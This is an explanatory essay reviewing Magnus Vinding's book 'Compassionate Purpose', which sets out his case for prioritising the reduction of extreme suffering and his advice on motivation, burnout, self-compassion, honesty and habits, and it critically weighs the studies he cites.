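# Magnus Vinding's "Compassionate Purpose" and his writing on motivation for reducing suffering

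## What is "Compassionate Purpose", and what purpose does it propose?

*Compassionate Purpose: Personal Inspiration for a Better World* is a book by Magnus Vinding that combines moral philosophy and self-help. It discusses how people who want above all to reduce extreme suffering can stay motivated, healthy and effective. Vinding uses "extreme suffering" to mean suffering so intense that it calls for immediate relief, such as the agony of torture or of burning alive, in animals as well as humans. "Compassionate purpose" is his name for a lasting commitment to reducing suffering, above all extreme suffering.

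Vinding writes books and essays on how to reduce suffering. He has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen, according to the *Team* page of the Center for Reducing Suffering, which he and Tobias Baumann founded in 2020. The center's entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes it as a research group concerned with s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale in the future.

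The center reported in late 2025 that Vinding had finished a first draft and invited readers to look at some of the chapters. Vinding announced the finished book on 5 May 2026. He published it himself and gives it away as a PDF, an EPUB file and an AI-narrated recording, alongside paid print and e-book editions. A reader made the recording after seeing the announcement. In his acknowledgements, Vinding also thanks AI models for help with literature searches and editing.

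*Compassionate Purpose* completes a three-book series. Vinding explains that *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) covers the moral foundations, *Reasoned Politics* (2022) covers the political and institutional side, and the new book covers the personal side. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering.

Vinding wrote the book to fill what he sees as a gap between self-help and impartial ethics. Self-help books can be very motivating, but they seldom rest on a clear ethical basis and usually help readers pursue whatever goals they already have. Books on impartial ethics, which gives equal weight to everyone's interests, discuss which goals are worth having but rarely motivate readers. His fifteen chapters therefore cover moral argument as well as sleep, friendship and career choice, and an appendix gives doses for vitamin supplements.

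### The moral case

Vinding opens the moral argument by asking why anyone should help others at all. His main answer appeals to common sense. A comfortable person can do far more good for others than within her own life, because the world is large and resources that are modest for her can make an enormous difference to someone else. He adds a more philosophical argument about personal identity, which is that other sentient beings are "essentially different versions of you", and on that view it makes little sense to put one's own welfare above theirs. This second argument is weaker, because somebody who stops believing in a deep, separate self might just as well conclude that she has less reason to care about her own future. Vinding does not need it, and tells readers they can reject it and still have good reasons to help.

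Vinding argues for concentrating on extreme suffering partly by appealing to how people respond when they encounter it directly. Ordinary concerns look trivial in front of someone who is screaming and trying to escape unbearable pain. The pain is just as real when nobody is watching, so a person who finds it overridingly important up close has reason to give it the same weight at a distance. Vinding also invokes the Golden Rule, because there is probably no situation in which we would want help more than when we were in agony and unable to relieve it ourselves.

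These appeals show that extreme suffering matters a great deal. To show that it matters more than other things, Vinding argues that suffering and happiness are asymmetric. He sees the difference between an untroubled state and the most extreme suffering as a grave and urgent problem, but thinks an untroubled person's lack of intense joy is no problem at all. He concludes, partly from this asymmetry, that pleasure elsewhere cannot outweigh the very worst suffering. If one person burns alive, no number of blissful experiences in other people makes up for it, unless those experiences themselves relieve suffering. He also holds that it is wrong to spend resources on creating future pleasure for its own sake when they could prevent extreme suffering.

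A more moderate claim is that happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, but only in very large amounts. Vinding suggests one might hold that it would take many years of the most intense bliss to outweigh a full day of torture. He gives no exact figure, but if it took ten years, for example, a day of torture would weigh as much as 3,650 days of bliss. A person who weighs risks in proportion to their probability could then reasonably accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of the torture in return for a single day of bliss. If nothing can outweigh the torture, the same person should refuse the gamble, however small the chance of torture and however long the bliss.

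The asymmetry is also most open to objection here. A classical utilitarian, who measures pleasure and pain on a single scale, can agree that the untroubled person has no complaint and needs no urgent help, but it does not follow that great joy would add nothing of value to her life. Vinding's argument has to get from "no problem", a judgment about need and urgency, to the claim about outweighing, which concerns value. Everyday choices seem to favour the utilitarian. People drive to concerts although they know that a few drivers burn to death in crashes. If no amount of enjoyment could compensate for such a death, it is hard to see how the drive could be reasonable.

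Vinding's exception for pleasures that relieve suffering could justify the drive to the concert, since the concert may also relieve boredom or loneliness. But a defender who relies on this exception has to find some hidden distress behind every pleasure for which people sensibly run a small risk, which is a strong claim. The "many years of bliss" version permits the drive without that claim, and it still favours preventing torture over creating pleasure in nearly any decision about where to put money or effort, as the rest of the book requires.

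Vinding believes that reducing extreme suffering ultimately matters most, but he asks readers only to count it among their core priorities. They can then adopt the purpose to the extent that they find it plausible. A wide range of moral views would support giving it that priority, which is enough to justify spending a significant share of one's resources on the problem. However, a reader who ranks extreme suffering alongside, say, family and scientific discovery gets little help from this position when those priorities conflict.

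### From an abstract aim to traits and habits

"Reduce extreme suffering" is too broad an instruction to act on directly, so Vinding's framework translates it into traits, habits and attitudes that a person can work on, such as self-compassion, openness to criticism, good social relations and physical health. The test for each is compassionate impact, meaning how much suffering a person actually reduces rather than how compassionate she feels.

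Vinding applies the old idea of the golden mean, the right point between too much and too little, to personal traits. He argues that a person should develop each good trait to the degree that generally best helps prevent extreme suffering, so more of it is not always better. He also describes a "golden range" of good-enough conduct between two extremes, so that readers don't have to search for one perfect point.

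Two invented characters show how a person can fall outside the range on either side. Ben works so hard to reduce suffering that he sleeps five hours a night, never exercises and rarely sees friends. He has constant low-grade burnout and brain fog, and he keeps making serious mistakes. Lea cares just as much and has read extensively, but she believes she must get her life in order, with settled routines and a calm mind, before she can contribute. She never quite gets there, and she does very little.

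Ben and Lea are both committed, but they need different advice. Ben needs to hear "Look after yourself first", which Lea has been telling herself for years. Within Vinding's framework, Ben's five hours of sleep are a problem because they undermine his work for others. If he could thrive on five hours, impact alone would give him no reason to sleep more. Elsewhere Vinding tempers this focus on impact by asking for harmony, as far as possible, between a person's own needs and her purpose.

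Ben and Lea are easy to judge because Vinding tells us how things turn out for them. Real people cannot observe how much suffering they would have prevented with an extra hour of sleep, so they have to go by signs such as exhaustion, errors or a long stretch without any action. Vinding concedes that the question of which traits best serve the aim can hardly be answered precisely. The right degree of a trait also varies with the person and the setting. Some people work best in good order and others in a creative mess, and agreeableness is useful with a fair-minded colleague but a liability with someone who wants to exploit you.

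Progress on one trait also doesn't reliably carry over to the rest. Vinding cites research on "far transfer", the use of learning from one domain in a dissimilar one, which generally finds limited effects. A person can know a great deal and have little compassion, or be kind to everyone she meets and indifferent to distant strangers. Since nobody can work on everything at once, he tells readers to begin with their main bottleneck, the domain in which their current habits fall furthest outside the golden range and reduce their impact the most. It might be irregular bedtimes, doomscrolling or harsh self-criticism, and he recommends asking other people, who may see it more clearly. He then advises taking the most effective step that is realistic for the reader. For this reason, he calls the book a toolkit rather than a checklist.

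### What a purpose does for the person who has it

Vinding's first chapter, which comes before the moral case, reviews evidence that having a purpose benefits the person who has it. He offers these benefits as encouragement and says he does not consider them among the strongest reasons to adopt a compassionate purpose. This fits his view that people should decide on their values through reflection and then meet their emotional needs in ways consistent with those values.

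The chapter begins with the benefits of challenge. Vinding cites a study in which people with large amounts of free time reported lower wellbeing than people with moderate amounts, with the best results at around two to five hours a day. He then turns to purpose in general. People with a stronger sense of purpose report less stress although they face as many daily stressors as others, and their self-esteem depends less on "likes" on social media. They also have lower rates of cardiovascular disease and dementia, and they live longer. *Purpose in life as a predictor of mortality across adulthood* found that over 14 years of follow-up, purposeful people outlived others even after adjustment for other markers of psychological wellbeing.

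Vinding bases his case for the benefits of a prosocial purpose, one that aims to help others, partly on a 13-year follow-up of college students. His description matches Hill, Burrow and colleagues (2009), *Collegiate purpose orientations and well-being in early and middle adulthood*. The study started from a survey in which 1,748 final-year students at a private Catholic university in the American Midwest rated the importance of 17 life goals on a four-point scale. A factor analysis, which finds sets of items that people tend to rate alike, sorted 15 of the goals into four orientations: prosocial, financial, creative and personal recognition. About 13 years later, 416 of these students, then 35 years old on average, completed an online questionnaire with five measures of how they were doing.

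The table shows the results for the prosocial orientation. Each coefficient is the difference in the later measure, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in prosocial goals at about age 22, controlling for sex and the other three orientations.

| Measure at about age 35 | Coefficient for prosocial goals |
|---|---|
| Generativity (commitment to guiding the next generation) | 0.29 |
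| Personal growth | 0.23 |
| Integrity (commitment to one's ethical principles) | 0.23 |
| Purpose in life, Youth Purpose Scale | 0.18 |
| Purpose in life, Ryff's scale | 0.07 (not statistically significant) |

The financial, creative and recognition orientations predicted none of the five. Vinding reports this contrast correctly but leaves out the null result in the last row. Students with prosocial goals therefore later had a stronger sense of purpose on only one of the two scales that Hill and colleagues used to measure it.

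The effects are also modest. On their own, prosocial goals account for roughly 4 to 10 percent of the variation in the four measures they predict. Generativity is close to being a prosocial goal itself, so its link with prosocial goals partly reflects that people who cared about helping at 22 still care at 35.

A feeling of growth at 35 cannot have caused a questionnaire answer at 22, but something else may have produced both. A warm family or an outgoing temperament might lead a student to value helping and also make her more likely to feel later that she has grown. Hill and colleagues had no earlier scores on the five measures, so they could not check how the students differed at the outset. Fewer than a quarter of the original group took part in the follow-up, an unpaid survey that took most people an hour or more. The university also strongly promotes helping others, and the researchers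 suggest that students with other aims may have found less meaning there. The mortality findings have a similar weakness, because poor health could both reduce a person's sense of purpose and shorten her life.

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Vinding cites studies that randomly assigned people to spend money on themselves or on a stranger in need. Those who helped the stranger reported greater wellbeing, and the random assignment suggests that helping caused the difference. But a single act of spending is very different from a commitment that shapes someone's life.

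The evidence makes it credible that a purpose directed at others does most people some good, and it gives little support to the fear that such people generally end up worse off. It is less clear how far this applies to Vinding's own purpose, because none of the findings in the chapter concerns people who have made extreme suffering their central concern. Students who rated "helping others who are in difficulty" as essential, for example, were not committing themselves to think regularly about torture and slaughterhouses. Vinding acknowledges that people with a purpose like his may neglect themselves and burn out, or be overwhelmed by the scale of the world's suffering. He adds that such pitfalls "are by no means rare", and he makes avoiding them one of the book's main goals.

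## How can a person face extreme suffering without burning out?

Over the years, someone committed to reducing extreme suffering may burn out or gradually stop caring about the work. Vinding addresses both risks in chapters 3 to 7, and his answers overlap because he thinks a less painful motive is usually also a more lasting one.

### Renewing the motivation

Vinding argues that motivation has to be renewed regularly, unlike a fact such as the capital of France, which a person can remember for years after a few repetitions. Without renewal, concern for strangers drifts back towards self-interest, much as fitness declines without exercise. Some scholars think religious ritual provides this kind of renewal, because saying the same prayers every week keeps a congregation willing to cooperate even though its members learn nothing new from them. Vinding cites experiments in which religious rituals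 increased cooperation within the group.

Those experiments support the need for renewal, but they don't show that ritual can serve an impartial purpose. A ceremony that makes people more loyal to one another may do nothing for strangers or animals. Vinding therefore looks for stories whose heroes care about everyone. In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva works to free all sentient beings from suffering, and in one story the bodhisattva Avalokiteshvara grows eleven heads and a thousand hands to help them. Lady Justice, with her blindfold and scales, represents the impartiality that compassion lacks on its own. Samwise Gamgee, the loyal companion in *The Lord of the Rings*, is the underdog who keeps going when defeat looks certain.

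Vinding cites studies in which fiction about helping made people more helpful, so readers don't have to believe these stories to be inspired by them. He suspects that "moral elevation", the uplifting feeling of witnessing great virtue, explains part of the effect. He suggests regular practices such as rereading a moving prayer, listening to music, or asking what the best version of oneself would do next. He also warns that people can get so caught up in inspiration that it distorts their priorities, and that nobody should expect to feel inspired all the time.

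### Building something

Reducing suffering poses its own motivational problem because the goal is negative. People can't see the torture they prevented the way a builder can see walls go up. Vinding suggests translating the goal into constructive ones, such as building a community of people who work on the problem, adding to what they know, or improving institutions. He compares this to lifting a weight, which stores energy for later use. He also describes the whole effort as a fortress that protects sentient beings, with each contribution adding a brick.

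In principle, this changes only the description. Vinding calls the constructive goals proxies, and in his view a fortress that protected nobody would be worthless. In practice, a proxy also changes what a person pays attention to each day, and she may come to pursue it for its own sake. Suppose she runs a discussion group on animal suffering that grows from ten members to a hundred. The growth is satisfying, but if no member ever does anything for an animal, the group has prevented no suffering.

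The fortress image makes this mistake easier to make, because a wall protects people just by standing there, while a community or a research report protects people only once someone acts on it. Constructive goals should therefore be judged by their compassionate impact, just as personal traits are.

### Self-compassion after failure

Any long project involves mistakes, and Vinding thinks that how people treat themselves afterwards affects whether they can carry on. He recommends self-compassion, which means responding to one's own difficulties with sympathy and a wish to ease them. In one short exercise, a person first acknowledges the difficulty, for example by saying "this hurts", without fighting or analysing it. She then reminds herself that suffering is a normal part of life and that other people struggle too. Finally, she treats herself as a kind friend would.

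Self-pity lacks the second step. A person who pities herself dwells on her own misfortune, whereas people high in self-compassion tend to ruminate less. Self-compassion also differs from making excuses, because it doesn't require a person to deny that she did something wrong. *Beliefs About Self Compassion* (Chwyl et al., 2021) cites evidence that students who reflected on a setback with self-compassion were more willing to accept responsibility for their part in it.

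Vinding thinks avoiding harsh self-criticism is probably the most important part of self-compassion. Self-criticism is a key predictor of burnout among nurses, social workers and others in helping professions. But burnout could also increase self-criticism, since an exhausted nurse makes more mistakes and so has more to criticise herself for.

One worry is that people who go easy on themselves will stop trying. Breines and Chen tested this in four experiments, reported in *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (2012). In the third, 86 students at Berkeley took a vocabulary test so difficult that they averaged 4 out of 10. They were then randomly split into three groups. One group read that students commonly find such tests difficult and that they should try not to be too hard on themselves. Another read that they must be intelligent if they had got into Berkeley, and the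 third read no extra message. All the students could then study for a second test for as long as they liked.

The self-compassion group studied for 306 seconds on average, compared with 230 seconds in the self-esteem group and 203 seconds in the group without a message. Only the difference between the self-compassion group and the group without a message was statistically significant. Study times varied about twice as much in the self-compassion group as in the others, so a few students who studied for a very long time may have raised its average. On the second test, the groups scored 7.4, 6.9 and 7.0 out of 10, differences small enough to be due to chance.

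The experiment provides no sign that a kind message makes people lazy, and some evidence that it makes them try harder. The evidence that self-compassion works better than a compliment is weaker. The experiment also covers only a few minutes of effort after a minor failure, which is very different from burnout after years of work.

Vinding adds several techniques for other kinds of distress. Buddhists use the term "second arrow" for the frustration or shame that people add to existing pain, and he suggests avoiding it by resisting unavoidable pain less. He also draws on metacognitive therapy, which works on people's beliefs about their own thoughts, and suggests treating a worry like a ringing phone that one need not answer. People can also postpone worrying to a fixed time of day. For trauma and other persistent problems, he recommends specialised support and doesn't consider it selfish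 to take time for it.

### Compassion and emotional empathy

These techniques help with a person's own troubles, but someone who works on extreme suffering also has to face the pain of others. Psychologists call the pain this causes "empathic distress". Some awareness of suffering is necessary for doing anything about it, so Vinding doesn't advise looking away. He advises relying less on emotional empathy, which means sharing another's feelings, and more on compassion, which means concern for another's suffering together with the wish to relieve it. For example, a nurse can want her patient's fear to ease while staying calm herself.

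Some people may be reluctant to make this change. In its summary of the book, the Center for Reducing Suffering acknowledges that absorbing others' suffering can seem more meaningful or authentic, but warns that it may lead to burnout and leave people less able to help.

In *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that emotional empathy makes us focus on individual cases and lose sight of the bigger picture. He would replace it with "rational compassion", which leaves room for careful reasoning about costs and benefits. Vinding accepts much of this but rejects Bloom's conclusion that people who want to improve the world are better off without empathy. He cites a reply by the neuroscientists Christov-Moore and Iacoboni, who point to considerable evidence that emotional empathy is a precursor to compassion. If they are right, suppressing empathy might also weaken the compassion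 meant to replace it.

Vinding also concedes that compassion shares the biases Bloom finds in empathy. Compassion evolved largely to make parents care for their offspring, so it favours those who are close to us and hardly responds to the number of victims. Bloom's complaint about bias is therefore a good argument for adding reasoning to our feelings, but a poor one for preferring compassion to empathy. Preferring compassion requires evidence that it is less painful to feel or leads to more help.

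Vinding's main example is a study in which empathy training made people feel worse and compassion training later reversed the effect. His account fits Klimecki and colleagues (2014), *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, 25 women took a course in empathy and then one in compassion, while 28 others took two matched courses in memory skills. All were healthy volunteers who had never meditated, with an average age in the twenties.

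The empathy and compassion courses each took six hours on a single day, and the researchers encouraged practice at home. The empathy course trained the women to resonate with other people's feelings. According to UVA School of Medicine's *research update 17* (2019), the compassion course used guided reflections on loving-kindness. The researchers measured the women's feelings and brain activity in response to videos of human suffering.

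After the empathy course, the women reported more empathy and more negative feelings. Activity increased in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, two brain regions that earlier research had linked to empathy for pain. Memory training had no such effect. After the compassion course, the rise in negative feelings reversed and positive feelings increased. Activity rose in a separate network, which included the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex. Vinding adds that the women's reported empathy stayed about as high as before, which suggests they hadn't simply stopped responding to the people in the videos.

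The design leaves room for other explanations. The researchers didn't assign the women to the two groups at random, and everyone in the trained group took the empathy course first. Some of their distress might have faded without the compassion course. Comparing them with the memory group doesn't rule this out, because that group had no comparable rise in distress to recover from. The women also reported their own feelings shortly after training in kindness, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. How much they practised at home didn't predict any of the results, although 25 people are too few to rule out a connection.

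In an earlier experiment, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, in *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, tested compassion training without the empathy course and again reported changes in positive feelings. Other studies by different methods give the general idea moderate support:

- **A similar one-day course.** Leiberg and colleagues, in *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, compared compassion training with memory training and found more helping after the compassion course. Negative mood fell only in the compassion group, but positive mood rose in both groups, so better mood isn't specific to compassion training.
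- **A comparison of three kinds of mental training.** In *Differential benefits of mental training types*, ratings of compassion rose most after the module on emotions. The effect depended on the order of the modules, however. When the researchers compared each of three groups separately with people who had no training, only one showed a significant difference.
- **A randomised trial of training by app.** *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports gains in compassion for others of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, which is modest. People who trained in mindfulness improved as well.

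None of these three studies repeats the comparison that matters most to Vinding, between distress after empathy training and after compassion training. He also cites meta-analyses in which compassion meditation reduced self-reported depression and anxiety and increased helping. Together, the evidence makes it reasonable to expect compassion training to do some good and be less distressing than deliberately sharing others' pain, but it doesn't show that the training prevents burnout in people who deal with extreme suffering for years.

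Vinding suggests aiming for roughly a 70/30 split in favour of compassion over emotional empathy. This is a loose judgement, as none of the studies he describes compares one mixture with another. It also isn't clear whether the figures refer to hours of practice or strength of feeling. A reader can ignore the numbers and take the advice to mean "mostly compassion, but keep some empathy".

Vinding recommends training compassion with a meditation that begins with attention to the breath. The person then wishes for someone she loves to be free from suffering, and extends the same wish to herself, an acquaintance, someone she dislikes and finally all sentient beings. He also tells readers to promise themselves that their commitment will include looking after their own needs. People often shut down their compassion because they fear it will harm them, and an honest promise may reduce that fear.

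### Guilt about resting

Such a promise can be hard to keep. Vinding describes Nadia, who has planned to rest on a Saturday afternoon but can't settle. She lies on the couch reading about tragedies on her phone and feels like a fraud for not working. She asks herself how she can take a break when others need help. Her guilt keeps her from recovering, and she gets no work done either.

Vinding rejects this guilt because it does nothing for the beings she worries about, who would gain more from her recovery. He cites a meta-analysis in which breaks of ten minutes or less reduced fatigue and increased vigour. He says the aim during a break should be the rest itself, because trying to make it useful can spoil it. He gives a similar answer to people who feel guilty for being all right while others are in agony.

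In an essay on his website, Vinding adds a social argument for rest. He says people judge a moral view partly by what they expect it to do to their own lives, so visibly miserable advocates put others off. He doesn't recommend a show of happiness, which he thinks would backfire. Both arguments defend rest as useful, which invites the objection that they treat it only as a means.

He nevertheless wants people to keep a moderate proneness to guilt. Many studies link it to treating others well and avoiding wrongdoing, and he thinks critics who would drop guilt altogether go too far, as Bloom does with empathy. Guilt is useful when it concerns a specific act that falls short of a person's standards. If Nadia had broken a promise to a colleague, guilt might lead her to apologise, but she has nothing to put right when she is on the couch.

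Breines and Chen's second experiment suggests that guilt and self-compassion can work together. They asked 91 students to recall something they had recently done that still made them feel bad. Some then wrote to themselves about it with kindness, while others wrote about their own good qualities or about a hobby. The first group's desire to make amends and not repeat the act averaged 4.97 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 and 4.36 for the other two groups. The students only stated their intentions, and nobody checked whether they apologised. They all already felt guilty, and Breines and Chen doubt that self-compassion would help with a wrong that a person doesn't feel bad about.

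Nadia could reply that failing to work this afternoon *is* a specific act that falls short of her standards. Using Vinding's golden range, she would do better to ask whether her usual week contains enough work and enough rest than whether she could have done more good in this particular hour. If her week contains enough of both, she has no reason to question every free afternoon.

### Uncertainty and realistic hope

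Even a well-rested person may not know whether her work made any difference. Vinding tells her to accept that the work will always involve great uncertainty. She can still be confident that extreme suffering is worth preventing, and that virtues such as honesty and curiosity are useful in most situations. He also advises her to avoid irreversible bets, keep learning, and consult people who know more about the questions that trouble her most.

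This advice may help someone paralysed by doubt, although feeling calmer about a risk doesn't make it smaller. Vinding acknowledges that well-meant actions can cause a lot of harm, but he treats this as a reason to be cautious and well informed, not to be harsh towards oneself. Acceptance alone can't solve the further problem of how to choose between projects when nobody can foresee their total effects.

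The hope Vinding recommends is also limited to achieving as much as one realistically can, and it doesn't require believing that suffering will soon end. He retells the parable of a child who helps starfish on a beach where thousands lie stranded. When someone asks whether it makes any difference, the child helps another and answers that it makes a difference to that one. Likewise, preventing a single day of extreme suffering is worth a great deal even if countless other beings go on suffering.

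Vinding cites a study of 24 character strengths in which hope had the strongest association with life satisfaction. He also cites evidence that hope predicts academic performance even after accounting for intelligence, personality and earlier achievement. The first finding may arise partly because people whose lives go well become hopeful. The second concerns students, whose grades regularly show them whether their efforts are working. Someone trying to prevent suffering in the distant future may never get such feedback.

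For encouragement when the odds are poor, Vinding points to Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery and helped many others to freedom, and to Lewis Gompertz, who argued against the exploitation of animals in the early nineteenth century, when almost nobody else did. Gompertz's position is closer to that of many of Vinding's readers, because Tubman could see the people she had helped, while much of what Gompertz wanted for animals still hasn't happened two centuries later.

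## How does Vinding think such a person should live and check their motives?

In chapter 8, Vinding discusses the risk that someone who is well rested, hopeful and committed could still spend years on work that does more for her reputation than for anyone who is suffering. Chapters 9 to 12 cover the virtues, habits and relationships that he thinks a compassionate purpose needs.

### Hidden motives

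Vinding thinks the mind has many parts with conflicting aims, such as helping others, satisfying curiosity, finding a mate, belonging to a group and gaining a good reputation. When a person says she aims to help sentient beings as much as she can, she speaks for only one part of herself. He doesn't want her to suppress the other parts, because he doubts that anyone could live that way for long, and because curiosity or some concern for reputation can help the work. The danger is that she may mistake a self-serving motive for compassion and act on it.

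To explain how people could be mistaken about their own motives, Vinding quotes the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers: "We deceive ourselves the better to deceive others." Our ancestors competed for mates and allies, and a reputation for generosity helped them. Someone who admits to giving for the sake of admiration gets less of it, and she is most convincing in denying that motive if she believes the denial herself. Vinding notes that many critics who object to the word "deceive" accept a milder version of the claim, in which people strategically hide information from themselves.

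His main example is the desire for social status. He cites evidence that people want more recognition than others get, and often prefer a higher rank even if everyone ends up with less. People also tend to believe they care less about status than others do. If so, a person can't tell by introspection alone how much of her motivation is compassion.

The evolutionary part of the argument doesn't show that a person who helps today wants a better reputation, even if helping spread because it improved our ancestors' reputations. Parental love spread because parents who felt it left more descendants, but a father comforting his child isn't doing it to have more descendants. The evidence that people underrate their own interest in status is more direct, but it describes people on average and is hard to apply to one person, who might deny the motive whether or not she had it.

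### John's choice of project

Vinding illustrates the problem with a graph. The horizontal axis shows a person's social status, and the vertical axis shows how much extreme suffering she reduces. A curve marks the best combinations she can achieve. Small arrows below the curve show the pull of her desire for status, pointing right and somewhat downwards, towards more status and less suffering reduced.

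He then describes John, who sincerely wants to reduce suffering. John finds a neglected project that could probably spare many beings a great deal of suffering, but it is hard to explain and someone else would get the credit. John doesn't feel drawn to it. A more visible project has a less certain impact, but it would let him work with impressive ideas and earn recognition from people he admires. Without quite noticing, John builds a case for the visible project and convinces himself that it is the better one.

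Vinding gives no figures, so the numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumption that one point of status attracts John as much as preventing ten days of extreme suffering.

| | Neglected project | Visible project |
|---|---|---|
| Days of extreme suffering prevented | 100 | 60 |
| Status points for John | 1 | 6 |
| Total pull on John | 110 | 120 |
| Status points in a community that honours quiet work | 4 | 6 |
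| Total pull on John in that community | 140 | 120 |

In the ordinary setting, John chooses the visible project, and 40 days of extreme suffering go unprevented. He would probably be ashamed to make that trade openly, but the visible project's impact is so uncertain that he doesn't have to. If 60 days is the middle of a range from 10 to 110, he only needs to persuade himself that the true figure is near the top.

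Vinding thinks the same desire draws people towards popular topics, difficult ideas that show off their intelligence, and heroic solo projects when they could do more by helping a colleague. It also tempts them to teach when they should be learning. He admits that this last point should make him reflect on his own motives for writing the book. He also lists status and recognition among his own reasons for helping others in an earlier essay, *A convergence of moral motivations*. His candour is consistent with the theory, although it may also gain him status by making readers admire him.

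### Self-scrutiny and the influence of groups

His first remedy is self-scrutiny, which he describes as curiosity applied to oneself. He advises people to look for these distortions in their own work before other people's, since accusations mostly make others defensive. A person can ask what she has been most wrong about and how she might be making a similar mistake now. She can treat a colleague's criticism as a hypothesis that she should consider but need not accept.

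John, for example, could ask whether he would still prefer the visible project if someone else got the credit. If he wouldn't, he has reason to recheck his estimates. He shouldn't switch to the neglected project merely because it is obscure, since he can't infer from a bad motive how much suffering either project would prevent.

The second remedy is to build communities that reward the right things. In the last two rows of the table, John cares about status as much as before, but his friends give more credit for quiet work, so he chooses the better project. Vinding draws a second graph for such a community, with the arrows pointing up and to the right. He adds that a person shouldn't ignore status completely, because people are more willing to listen to someone who has some.

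However, communities also bias their members through loyalty to the group. Vinding cites a brain-scanning study in which people saw a painful stimulus applied to a hand labelled with a religion. They responded more strongly when the label named their own religion. In other experiments, people favoured their own group even when researchers had randomly labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". He compares beliefs to clothes, which keep us warm but can also show which team we support. A person may defend a belief because her friends hold it, without noticing that this is her reason.

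This limits the second remedy. Suppose everyone in John's community believes that a project prevents 100 days of extreme suffering when it prevents only 10. Their praise will then steer him towards a poor choice, and loyalty will discourage him from questioning it. Vinding advises being more critical of one's own group, more charitable to its rivals, and wary of intellectual heroes.

### Why follow virtues?

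John can compare two projects, but nobody can do that for every email, promise and conversation. Vinding therefore recommends relying on virtues such as honesty for most decisions and saving elaborate deliberation for the most important ones, such as which project to pursue.

Vinding's argument rests partly on research into bounded rationality, the study of decisions made with limited time and information. In this research, simple rules often do better than elaborate calculation, especially when outcomes are very uncertain. Even when calculating would give a slightly better answer, the time might be better spent on a bigger decision.

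He also thinks we can be more confident about average effects than about the effects of single acts. For example, it is easier to judge whether honesty helps across thousands of situations than to predict what one lie will do. Vinding compares this to the law of large numbers, which makes an average more predictable than any single result. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that is repeated every time, so if a person is wrong about which traits help, following them consistently will make things worse. Vinding sees this danger in cooperativeness, which can stop people from criticising one another and leave a whole group with misguided priorities.

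The remaining arguments concern bias and trust. Someone who decides case by case whether to be honest has many chances to rationalise what she already wants to do. A firm commitment to honesty leaves her fewer, and it also makes her predictable, so others can cooperate with her. If they catch her in a single lie, she may need years to regain their trust.

These are mostly arguments about consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains that a utilitarian would help someone in need because this maximises wellbeing, while a virtue ethicist would help because it is charitable or benevolent. Vinding allows that virtues may also matter for their own sake, but argues that reducing suffering is reason enough to cultivate them. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he extends the case to people who find no guidance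 in any view based on consequences.

Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola make a similar argument in *Virtues for Real-World Utilitarians*. They warn that people who try to meet impossibly strict standards risk psychological collapse. They argue that utilitarians should work on the psychological obstacles that reduce their impact most and that they can realistically overcome.

Vinding likewise chooses his virtues by how much difference they make and how easy they are to develop, so his list includes road safety and financial security as well as honesty and curiosity. He suggests saving enough for 6 to 12 months of basic living expenses before making "heroic" donations.

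### When honesty seems to cost too much

Suppose a campaigner is writing a report on caged hens. She believes that exaggerating an injury figure would raise the chance of a ban on cages from 50 to 60 percent. A ban would prevent a million days of severe suffering, so the exaggeration seems to prevent an expected 100,000 days. She puts the chance of exposure at 5 percent, and thinks exposure would ruin future work that would also prevent a million days. The expected loss is then 50,000 days, so she calculates that lying would reduce suffering on balance.

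If the chance of exposure is really 15 percent, the expected loss is 150,000 days and the same calculation favours honesty. The campaigner wants the ban, and perhaps the credit for it, so she is badly placed to choose between the two estimates. She has also left out how the lie might affect her own later honesty and public trust in other campaigners.

On Vinding's approach, she should publish the true figure. He treats virtues as strong defaults with rare exceptions. Lying in self-defence, for example, may be better than using violence, but he thinks the bar for justified deception is higher than people tend to realise. He allows campaigners to choose where to speak out, since honesty doesn't require them to raise every issue in every setting.

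This makes Vinding's approach more flexible than an absolute rule, but a person still has to judge when an exception applies, and the same biases can affect that judgement. Virtues don't settle John's problem either, because choosing a project is the kind of important decision for which Vinding recommends deliberation. John therefore has to rely on self-scrutiny and on what other people tell him.

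To support his claim that dishonesty tends to escalate, Vinding cites a study in which people's brains seemed to become less sensitive to dishonesty as they repeated it. His description fits an experiment by Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues. Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* reports that the researchers scanned the brains of 25 of the participants during the task, focusing on regions that respond to emotion, mainly the amygdala. Participants lied most when the lie benefited both them and the other person, but their lies grew over time only when they benefited themselves.

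The study is still useful evidence for a narrower claim than "lying leads to more lying". It gives little reason to expect lies told purely for someone else's sake to escalate. The hen campaigner's lie would be partly for her own sake, because a successful campaign would also improve her standing. A short laboratory task also can't show how people's honesty changes over years of campaigning.

### Habits and relationships

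Vinding's main advice on habits is to have only a few. He makes fun of "personal bureaucracy", in which someone has to run ten kilometres, do yoga, take a cold shower, meditate in three ways and write in a journal before she can start work. He recommends building new habits in small steps and replacing bad habits with specific alternatives, such as reading a book in the evening instead of scrolling on a phone. He also thinks good habits usually matter less than choosing the right aim.

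His advice on sleep is the most specific. In a study of more than 60,000 people, sleep regularity predicted mortality better than sleep duration. He suggests going to bed at about 10 pm and sleeping for seven to eight hours as a starting point, which readers can adjust. He concedes that most of the supporting studies are correlational, so illness or night shifts may explain part of the link. One draft reader's experience is encouraging but anecdotal. In a comment on *New book*, Vinding's post announcing publication, they said the chapter had persuaded them to keep a regular bedtime, after which they were less sleepy and had two more waking hours a day.

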